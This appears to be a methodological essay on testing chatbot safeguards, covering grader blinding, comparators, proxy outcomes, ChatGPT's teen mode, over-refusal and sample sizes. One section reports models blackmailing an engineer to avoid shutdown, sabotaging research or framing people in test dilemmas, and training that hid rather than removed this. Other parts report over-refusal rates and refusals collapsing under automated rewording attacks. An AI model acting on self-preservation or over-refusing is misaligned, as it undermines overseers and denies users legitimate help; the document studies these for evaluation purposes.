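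Graders should not know which version produced the reply they are scoring, because someone who expects the safeguard to help may score its replies too generously. Testers can shuffle the replies and remove labels, dates and file names, and they should do this for AI graders as well as human ones. The content of a reply can also reveal its source. If only the new feature supplies a helpline number, any grader who sees the number knows which version wrote the reply. The operator could remove the number before grading and ask graders to judge specific harms from a written list.

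Srinivasan and colleagues didn't need a grader for their main results on the two programming jobs, because a program counted the missed patients and false articles. To explain those results, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts and mark whether anyone had tested the finished system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis job. But the researchers had told the grader how each run turned out, so that it would know what harm looked like in that run. They required a word-for-word quotation for every mark, which helps, but a grader that knows a run went badly may still search it harder for negligence. The researchers also caution that they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on weaker evidence than the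 scores do.

### AI agents against 28 researchers

Teams can easily overlook the need to put equal effort into a new safeguard and its comparator. If a team spends months tuning its safeguard and an afternoon setting up the comparator, the new safeguard will usually perform better.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues comparing AI agents with people shows how difficult it is to choose the right comparison. For each of ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to manipulative prompts, they chose a small open model that showed the problem. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, seeing how each scored on three to five benchmarks, and trying again. For seven of the failures, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours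 for each idea. The researchers carried out every human idea as written, trained the same model with it three times, and scored it in the same way.

The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The model, benchmarks and rules were the same for both. The cost was also similar by one measure. Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, and eight hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour costs $1,200, though the agents also used far more computing power for training.

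The people submitted an idea and never saw its score, while the agents could learn from the results of around 150 attempts at each failure and kept the best one. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and decline to call this a direct comparison. The result is good evidence that agents with feedback outperform experts without it, but weak evidence about which group has better ideas.

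Another of their experiments tests the ideas more fairly. They started 30 new AI runs from the human ideas, one idea each, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Everything else was the same, including the opportunity to improve through feedback. Both sets ended with similar scores, so the human ideas gave the agents no measurable advantage as starting points.

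The choice of human comparator also changes how large the AI advantage looks. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and that six researchers closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the winning methods from several runs, while the researchers' figure averages all the human ideas, good and bad. Anthropic also says that the best AI method performed 20% better than the best human one. That would mean the best human idea closed between 60% and 70% of the gap, depending on whether the 20% is relative or in percentage points. Someone choosing a safeguard would want the best one available from each source, so comparing the best methods is more useful.

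Chen and colleagues also compared the trained models with the untrained ones to check for side effects, and rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. But as Chen, Wen and Kirchner explain in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the web version of the study, this check would usually miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet all ten passed the check. Failing to find a clear loss does not show that there is none. Showing that takes a separate kind of test, which a later section explains.

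For flattery, the web version also reports what happened when the agents were limited in which training methods they could use. When they could use only ordinary training on example answers, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Allowing one more technique, in which the model learns to imitate a better-behaved version of itself, raised that to 18.7%, and lifting all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run on one small model, so the results are only tentative evidence about which techniques matter.

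### Reporting results before and after mitigation

A company that publishes only its final harm rate doesn't show how much its safeguards reduced harm. Two chatbots might each give harmful replies in 2.2% of risky conversations, when without safeguards the first would have done so in 4% and the second in 2.3%. The second company's safeguard does almost nothing, and that may go unnoticed until the company adopts a new model that would give harmful replies far more often.

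In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, asked companies to report two kinds of tests for dangerous knowledge: what a model can do before any safety measures, and whether it refuses dangerous requests afterwards. The first shows how dangerous the model could be if someone bypasses or removes the safeguards, and the second shows whether the safeguards work. By their account, OpenAI had published both for o1, Google only the second for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic only the first for Claude 3.5.

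Bowen and colleagues illustrated the point with four models that companies have long since replaced. On a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 answered 70% to 75% of questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a weapon. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the other three models with fewer than 15%. The knowledge test alone would have made GPT-4o and o1 look equally worrying, even though o1 complied far less often. The refusal test alone would not have shown that o1's safeguards were holding back much more knowledge than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

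Bowen and colleagues' case study is weaker than the reporting they recommend. Outsiders can't switch off a company's safety training, so the team estimated the models' knowledge from questions too innocuous to trigger a refusal. They didn't test GPT-4o without its safeguards, so they can't tell whether those safeguards had cut compliance from 95% to 50% or from 55% to 50%. Only OpenAI could have run that comparison, which is why Bowen and colleagues also want government testing institutes to get access to models before companies add safety measures.

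### ChatGPT before and after its teen mode

When outsiders can't switch a safeguard off, they can sometimes test the product before and after the safeguard launches. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a bundle of settings, instructions, filters and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that appear to belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that it tested teen accounts from 13 July to 17 August and again from 25 August to 28 September. It sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each period.

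Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that the chatbot should point to a crisis resource in response to 201 of the 390 mental health prompts. The testers ran those prompts in both periods on accounts with a listed age of 13 and a linked parent account.

| Share of replies that… | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the teen to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
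| gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the teen to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent language, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT already had parental controls and some protections for teenagers before August, so the comparison here is with the previous safeguard. That suits the question a parent would ask, whether teenagers are better protected than they were. It doesn't show how either version compares with ChatGPT without any teen protections.

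The figures are good evidence that teen accounts like these got hotline numbers less often in September than in July. They are much weaker evidence that teen mode was the cause, and Common Sense Media acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effect of the new settings from that of any change in the underlying model. Yicai's *OpenAI：面向免费用户 将默认模型升级为GPT-5.6 LUNA* (2026), a Chinese business news item, reports that on 7 August, during the "before" period, OpenAI began updating GPT-5.6 Sol for paying subscribers so that it gave more focused answers. Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a new generation of model on 3 September, during the "after" period. It is unclear which model answered which test prompt.

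Some of the changes resemble the effects of a model update. After the launch, replies were about half as long, and the share that asked the teenager a question fell from nearly all to 13%. Common Sense Media objects because a question such as "are you safe right now?" is how a clinician finds out how urgent a crisis is. But *OpenAI replaces ChatGPT default model with GPT-5.5 Instant* (Tarre, 2026) reports that an update in May, months before teen mode, had also made ChatGPT more concise and less likely to ask follow-up questions. After the launch, the share of replies that included hotline numbers fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for drug use. Either a deliberate teen policy or a new model that behaves differently could have produced that pattern.

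Common Sense Media could have better separated the effect of teen mode from that of model updates by sending the same prompts to adult accounts in both periods. If the rate at which ChatGPT gave hotline numbers had fallen by 8 points for adults and 10 for teenagers, teen mode would account for only about 2 points of the fall. This estimate assumes that the model updates would have affected both kinds of account equally, but it would still have been much better than having no adult comparison. The testers did set up accounts for 19-year-olds, but only after the launch, to see whether ChatGPT would notice that the users were really children. OpenAI could do better still by testing one model with teen mode on and off on the same day. That would measure the combined effect of teen mode's features, and finding the feature responsible would require tests that remove individual features.

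Common Sense Media also does not describe hiding from scorers which period a reply came from, and it did not measure how often scorers agreed. These weaknesses matter little when scorers check whether a reply contains a phone number, but more when they judge its quality.

One of the group's main conclusions does not depend on a comparator. The group requires a chatbot to point to some resource in at least 95% of the cases that call for one. ChatGPT's rates in the two periods, 77% and 74%, were both well below that standard, whatever caused the difference between them.

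The dispute with OpenAI has mostly been about parental alerts, which should tell a linked parent when a teenager's conversation suggests serious danger. Testers set up more than a dozen new linked accounts and wrote as teenagers in crisis for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. Common Sense Media received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and inferred that the system responds more to accumulated history than to the severity of a message. OpenAI told Marketplace, in *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. It told the testers that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can start. It also blamed a possible technical fault, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Common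 Sense Media answered that it had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that teen mode was fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*.

Some of the accounts had been linked for more than three hours and produced no alert, which counts against OpenAI's explanation, though a technical fault could be the cause. OpenAI's objection doesn't affect the hotline figures, which come from the chatbot's own replies. But the alert test had no comparison that could show whether alerts take time to start working or depend on a user's history. Testers could link new accounts, use them only for homework questions for a week, and then run the same crisis conversations. If alerts arrive, OpenAI's explanation is probably right. If they don't, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months and mentions suicide for the first time may be as poorly covered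 as Common Sense Media fears.

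## Choosing an outcome that stands for real harm

Most safeguard evaluations measure a proxy for harm, because testers can collect refusals, toxicity scores and crisis-line mentions from text within hours, whereas injuries and deaths are rare, come late and mostly happen where testers can't observe them. Common Sense Media, for example, counted how often ChatGPT's replies named a hotline. It did not measure how many teenagers called one or whether the call helped, and few tests of chatbot safeguards do.

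A proxy can stand in for a harm only if changing the proxy changes the harm in the same people. It isn't enough for the two to occur together. Yellow fingers and lung cancer often occur together because smoking causes both, but scrubbing the fingers does not prevent the cancer. Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make" in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), using the medical term for a proxy.

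### Heart drugs that corrected the symptom

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors who had many extra heartbeats were at high risk of sudden death. New drugs, including encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats. *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), an article by a cardiologist at the US National Institutes of Health, describes how doctors reasoned that the drugs should therefore prevent sudden deaths. Many doctors found this so obvious that they thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo. According to Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 Americans a year came to take these drugs, although nobody had tested whether they saved lives.

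The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats prevent sudden death. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, and only then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. Everyone in the drug group was therefore a success by the proxy, suppression of extra beats. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%), according to the medical digest Journal Watch. That is one extra death for every 21 patients treated. There were 43 sudden deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

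The researchers also found no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure or further non-fatal heart attacks. If they had not counted deaths, the drugs would have looked effective and well tolerated.

Fleming and DeMets describe several ways in which a proxy can fail, and each has a counterpart in the invented crisis-response feature. The proxy may accompany the harm without causing it, like the yellow fingers. The harm may also have several causes, only one of which the treatment changes. For example, the chatbot may stop giving harmful replies while a user still gets worse from talking to it all night. The treatment may also help in a way that the proxy misses, as a kind reply without a phone number might. They consider unintended effects of the treatment the most important failure. For instance, if the helpline number drove some users away, the count of harmful replies could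 still fall.

A proxy can work for one treatment and fail for another. Fleming and DeMets cite a pooled analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, mostly older ones. Cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, which left overall deaths 1% higher. Simvastatin, a statin, later cut cholesterol by 25% and overall deaths by 30% in patients with heart disease. Evidence that a proxy worked for an earlier safeguard is therefore weak support for using it with a new one that works differently.

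A trial's result also depends on which patients it enrolls. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went too far in applying the trial's result to people with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial never enrolled.

### Refusals and crisis-line mentions

Refusal rates can be a poor proxy for harm, because a model can refuse less often without giving more harmful answers. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models on their own with the same models inside software that turns them into research assistants. On its own, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused 46% of requests and gave harmful answers to 2.7%. Inside an assistant called DrugAgent, it refused 8.7% and gave harmful answers to 1.3%. But when an attacking program kept rewording its requests, GPT-5.5's refusals fell from 80% to 6% inside another assistant, and its harmful answers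 rose from 2% to 60%. Refusals fell sharply in both cases, so the difference in harm was visible only from counting harmful answers.

Some proxies can also barely show improvement because most models already score near the maximum. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a public comparison of 81 models. On three of its four sets of dangerous requests, almost every model passed almost every item. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%, but a quarter of its items ask for copyrighted text, and the researchers found that no single ability to refuse explained which items the models passed. A safeguard could therefore raise a model's HarmBench score just by stopping it from reproducing books, without making it any less likely to help with weapons.

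A safeguard's measured effect may depend on which benchmark is used. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked the models differently. Rankings on one widely reported test of social bias were closer to those on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

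Crisis-line mentions have the same ceiling problem. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them. (Common Sense Media's hotline figures were far lower, but its prompts also covered problems such as depression and drug use, and it tested the ChatGPT app rather than the bare model.) The simulated user then declined the help up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

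Persistence isn't obviously a better proxy, though. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Of all the replies that urged outside help, 2% asked what was keeping the user from seeking it. Nepal and colleagues say nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be.

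Even when a chatbot recommends a helpline well, the user still has to contact it. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tested this step on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. They studied 1,222 visitors with severe suicidal thoughts and little inclination to call, randomly assigning half to read a message answering their own stated reason for not calling and half to read general advice. Those who got the tailored message said they were more likely to contact the helpline later, but 33.1% of them used the direct link at the end, compared with 35.7% of the others. Measuring only stated intentions would have made the tailored message look effective. The trial can't rule out a later benefit, because the helpline is anonymous, and more than a third of the participants dropped out.

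The same message can also have opposite effects on different groups. Onie, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement*, ran search advertisements for a support site in Australia. Among people whose searches were explicitly suicidal, advertisements that named suicide roughly doubled the share who went on to use the site, from 1.10% to 2.13%. Among people searching for things like loneliness or debt, they roughly halved it, from 1.12% to 0.59%. The two sets of advertisements ran five months apart, so something else may have changed.

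### When reassurance interrupts therapy

Prolonged exposure is a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which the patient recounts a traumatic memory in detail without trying to escape the distress. Patients improve by learning from experience that they can bear it. A therapist who comforts them halfway through, or steers them back to the present, interrupts that learning and reinforces the habit of avoiding the memory.

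In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) gave four models 250 scenes from simulated sessions of this therapy. Three AI judges scored each reply on several questions, including whether it acknowledged the patient's distress and whether a therapist following the treatment would say it. The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the 175 scenes just short of a crisis and for the six most severe scenes.

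| Model | Acknowledged distress, near-crisis scenes | Appropriate, near-crisis scenes | Appropriate, most severe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Nearly all of these replies would have passed a test of warmth alone. In one scene, a patient reliving a car crash described shaking and being unable to move. The reference reply, from a model trained on the treatment, asked for a distress rating, which keeps the patient in the memory. Qwen told the patient that they were safe in the room and suggested a slow breath. Between 34% and 42% of the replies from Sonnet, Qwen and Gemini contained the words "you are safe".

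The judges also flagged 274 replies that mentioned crisis lines or emergency services during the exercise, half of them from Gemini and only two from Sonnet. These replies treated a memory as an emergency, though mentioning such services could be sensible in an ordinary chat. Gemini sometimes went further, as when it advised a patient who recalled being held hostage to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

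The second half of the study used 146 written exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the model challenges an unhelpful thought and offers a more balanced one. All four models did well. The researchers then added a sentence about self-harm to 29 harmless exercises. GPT-OSS-20B completed 71% of these, down from 92% of the original exercises. Judges flagged a safety insertion, typically a check-in after the exercise, in 31% of Sonnet's replies, up from 0.7%. Qwen and Gemini hardly changed.

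Suhas and colleagues treat the exposure scenes and the exercises as ranking the models the same way, but their figures don't support that. Qwen and Gemini were among the weak models in the exposure scenes and the steadiest in the exercises, while Sonnet did best in the exposure scenes and interrupted often in the exercises. It is also debatable whether Sonnet was wrong to check on someone who had just mentioned thoughts of self-harm, and many therapists would do the same.

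The most quoted scores, 0.22 to 0.33, come from six scenes, and the paper gives two different figures for Sonnet on those scenes, 0.72 and 0.33. The drop among the 175 near-crisis scenes is smaller but much better supported. No clinician did any of the scoring, and the judges often disagreed about appropriateness. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 0.52 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90, apparently because GPT-5.4 judged the replies as ordinary supportive conversation.

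The study also lacks the comparison needed to support its title. All four models had gone through safety training, so the researchers could not compare any of them with the same model before that training. Their explanation is plausible, since such training rewards reassurance and referrals to crisis lines, but a model might also learn these habits from ordinary text. No patients took part, so the study did not measure recovery. How closely a reply follows the treatment is a proxy for recovery, though a better one than warmth.

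### A safeguard tuned on its own test

A proxy that worked at the start of a project can stop working once developers train against it. Anthropic's earlier research found that Claude and other companies' models sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer in a fictional story to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train such behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4, with results measured on three invented dilemmas that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

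To reduce misbehaviour on the test, the researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which it resisted temptation. Using about 10,000 of these responses lowered the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. Responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and more of the same data lowered it to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a broader range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

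Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. The 22% result had been a useful warning. After training, anyone relying on the test would have concluded that the problem was gone, when most of it remained.

Another dataset contained conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. These conversations were very different from the test because the model had no temptation to resist. About 3 million tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word) of this data improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test, and led to better results on the broad audit. A good test score is stronger evidence when the training didn't resemble the test. The broad audit is still an imperfect measure, and Anthropic says elsewhere that such audits are "only proxies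 for real-world misalignment".

The operator of the invented chatbot could fool itself in the same way. Suppose its engineers adjusted the crisis feature for weeks against one set of risky conversations, until harmful replies in that set fell from 4% to 1.2%. Part of the fall would come from fitting the feature to those conversations. If the rate is 2.2% on conversations that nobody used for tuning, the operator should publish a reduction of 45% rather than 70%.

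New test conversations written by the same people using the same method may not be enough. Kutasov's training dilemmas resembled the test items without duplicating them, and the training still failed to carry over. A fresh test should differ in kind, for example by using longer conversations, different writers or another way of scoring harm. The test is no longer fresh once someone changes the safeguard in response to its results.

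### Harm that builds up over weeks

Some harms don't appear in any single reply. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a minority of chatbot users who drift over days or weeks toward delusions or a suicidal crisis. Others lose sleep, withdraw from people or use the chatbot compulsively, even though it writes nothing overtly unsafe. A chatbot that agrees slightly too readily could pass a check on each of 300 replies and still leave someone convinced of a delusion.

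Many tests score a single reply, and newer ones often stop after about five exchanges, but the harmful conversations that worry clinicians can run to hundreds. Longer tests can reveal differences that a single-reply test would miss. In a 40-turn evaluation by OpenAI, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew, while the October version held steady.

Reading the transcript more closely solves only part of the problem. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. They want researchers to ask users after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider contrary evidence and how strong their urge to continue is, and then to track their sleep and behaviour. They also propose asking clinicians to report suspected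 cases and, with patients' consent, linking chat transcripts to health records.

The article is an opinion piece by clinicians and researchers, and it offers limited evidence on whether chatbots cause harm. Surveys link heavy chatbot use to worse mental health, but people who are already unwell may turn to chatbots more. There is still a case for measuring outcomes over weeks, because a test that ends after one reply can't detect harm that develops slowly, whatever its cause.

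### Counting over-refusal

Over-refusal means turning away a legitimate request because a safeguard mistakes it for a dangerous one. A chatbot that refused everything would have a harm rate of zero on most tests, so judging safeguards by harm rate alone favors refusing more. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, cites an earlier comparison of 32 models in which those that blocked more toxic prompts also rejected more harmless ones. It also cites training that reduced over-refusal without making models less safe, so the trade-off is not fixed.

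Measured over-refusal depends on the test. According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a model that looks well balanced on one benchmark may refuse heavily on another. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, over-refused when it declined to explain how to kill a "Python process", which is a running program. Two AI judges agreed almost perfectly on which replies were over-refusals but much less on which were harmful, so over-refusal is the easier of the two to measure.

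At the invented example's rates, the feature prevents 18 harmful replies per million conversations. If it also misfires in 0.5% of the 999,000 that aren't risky, about 5,000 people get a crisis message they didn't need, or roughly 280 for each harmful reply prevented. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff if the message is a line at the bottom of a useful answer, but it is a much worse one if the chatbot stops talking to someone whose mother has just died. Ending a conversation abruptly may also do damage. Morrin and colleagues note that patients whose psychotherapy ends prematurely tend to do worse, though nobody has shown that a chatbot's refusal has the same effect. A weapons filter does a different kind of harm when it turns away legitimate biologists.

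### Picking the outcomes

An operator can settle its outcomes in five steps before it runs the main test.

1. **Write down the harm in people.** For the crisis feature, this might be a user who attempts suicide or is injured within a month of a risky conversation. Then list the steps that connect a chatbot's reply to that harm, including ways in which the feature could make it worse.
2. **Pick one main outcome.** It should be as close to the harm as the operator can measure and have room to improve. The share of risky conversations that contain a harmful reply would do, provided that graders read the whole conversation, including what happens after the user declines help. A mention of a crisis line would not, since almost every chatbot already gives one.
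3. **List the side effects and set limits.** Useful counts include needless crisis messages, users who break off the conversation, and changes in sleep or hours of use over several weeks. The operator should decide in advance how much of each it will accept, so that a good main result can't excuse a bad side effect afterwards.
4. **Test the proxy.** Let chance assign users to the feature, to variants of it (one with gentler wording, say, and one without the phone number) or to the chatbot without it. Record harmful replies, and ask users some days later how they are and whether they contacted anyone. If the variants that cut harmful replies most also leave users best off, the proxy has earned some trust for safeguards of this type. Comparing individual users is not enough, because people who had better conversations may have been less distressed to begin with.
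5. **Hold back a fresh measure.** Somebody other than the engineers should keep it, and the operator should use it once, on the final version.

Step 4 will often be too slow or expensive, and deaths will usually be too rare to measure in any trial one company could run. In that case, the operator should publish the claim it has tested, that the feature reduces harmful replies, and say that its effect on users is unknown.

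## Deciding how much testing is enough

The operator can use its held-back test only once, so the test has to be large enough the first time. The size needed depends mainly on how rare the harm is and on whether the operator wants to describe one version of the chatbot or show that two versions differ.

### When a test finds no harm

Suppose a system gives a harmful reply to a share p of prompts. Each prompt then has a 1 − p chance of going well, and the chance that n independent prompts all go well is

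(1 − p)ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A system that fails on 1% of prompts has a 0.5% chance of getting through that many without a failure, while a system that fails on 0.1% has a 59.4% chance. Kaur calls the chance that an unsafe system passes a test by luck the false-certification probability.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
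|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The same formula gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With more than about 30 prompts, that is very close to

3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 520 prompts with no failures, the bound is about 0.57%, or one failure in 174 prompts. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures, but this doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.57%.

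Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read about or achieve a complication rate of zero. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can't rule out a complication rate of 3%. Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule within subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 50 of the operator's test conversations come from teenagers and none of them fail, the failure rate among teenagers could still be about 6%, however many conversations were tested in total.

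*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical studies, recommends asking of any report of zero harm how many patients the researchers studied and for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The rule of three accounts only for the number of cases studied. If a grader misses half of all harmful replies, 520 prompts with no harmful replies flagged bound the rate of harmful replies that the grader catches at 0.57%, and the real rate at about 1.1%.

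### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

A regulator deciding whether to trust a system needs to know how much more likely the clean result would be if the system were acceptable than if it were dangerous. Kaur compares a dangerous failure rate p with an acceptable rate q, and divides the chance of a clean result under the first by its chance under the second:

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)]ⁿ

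This number is a likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds that the system is dangerous by the ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 means the test was uninformative, and a ratio near 0 means it was very reassuring.

Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to fail on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. After 520 prompts without a failure, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower one is 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the likelihood ratio is 0.77 and the probability drops only to 44%. A system with either of these rates would usually pass a test of that size, so passing does little to distinguish them.

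Rearranging the formula shows how many clean prompts it takes to cut the odds by a factor of k:

n ≈ ln(k) ÷ (p − q)

To cut the odds tenfold when the dangerous rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the operator needs about 2.3 ÷ 0.005, or 460 prompts (458 by the exact formula). The number grows in proportion as harm gets rarer. Kaur calculates this number for several claims, setting the acceptable rate at half the dangerous one in the three rows about odds.

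| What a clean result would support | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of danger fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Unsafe system passes under 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of danger fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of danger fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

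A test of any size also supports an upper bound on the rate of harm. Someone who tests 520 prompts and finds no harmful replies can say that the rate is probably below one in 174. If the harm may occur once in 10,000 replies, they still can't say much about whether the system is dangerous.

The choice of row depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. If a regulator starts from even odds and thinks releasing a dangerous system is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, the regulator should use the hundredfold row under Kaur's rule. That row requires 915 prompts for a 1% harm, which is an afternoon's work, and about 92,000 for a 0.01% harm.

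Kaur uses these figures to defend safety benchmarks against critics who call them nearly worthless. She argues that when harm is common, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is a little misleading because a single failure also favours the safer rate, just less strongly than none. In 520 prompts, a system with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times, and one with a 0.5% rate should fail two or three times. For rarer harms, a single failure counts against the system. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in 520 prompts raises the probability of the worse rate from 50% to 61%. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the system is capable of the harm, and no number of clean results can disprove that.

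The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the central bound dates from 1983. The paper adds a way for a company to work out, before it runs a test, what claims a good result would justify.

### Detecting a difference between two versions

The operator claims that the crisis-response feature reduces harm. Supporting that claim takes much more testing than bounding the harm rate of one chatbot, because the harm rates with and without the feature are both uncertain, and the difference between them is smaller than either.

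Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. A standard formula gives the number of prompts that each version needs when the two rates are p₁ and p₂:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here a sets how often the test may raise a false alarm and b sets the power. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, a is 1.645 and b is 0.842. For a safeguard that halves a 1% harm rate, 6.183 × 0.014875 ÷ 0.000025 gives Kaur's figure of 3,679 prompts per version.

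That figure is for a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. A two-sided test, which can also detect that the safeguard made things worse, needs 4,670. Since the crisis feature might increase harm, the operator should run a two-sided test. The feature's harm rates are higher (4% and 2.2%), so its test needs about 1,450 conversations per version.

The operator doesn't know those rates in advance, but the clinicians estimate a fall of a quarter to a half. Detecting a fall of a quarter would take 5,300 conversations per version, and detecting a fall of a half would take 1,140. Testing whether the feature adds anything to the old keyword filter would take about 16,400 per version, because the rate there falls only from 1.9% to 1.5%.

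Suppose the operator runs 1,450 conversations on each version and finds 58 harmful ones without the feature and 32 with it. The difference is 1.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 3.1 points. The operator can say that the feature helps and publish that interval with the claim. But if it had decided that only a reduction of at least one point would justify the cost, this test would be too small to show a reduction that large.

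With only 200 conversations per version, the test would miss the real effect about four times in five. Statistically significant results would also overstate the effect, because a difference has to be about 3.4 points to be significant in a test that small, and the true difference is 1.8. A company that runs many small tests and publishes only the ones that worked will therefore overstate its safeguards, even if it reports every published result accurately.

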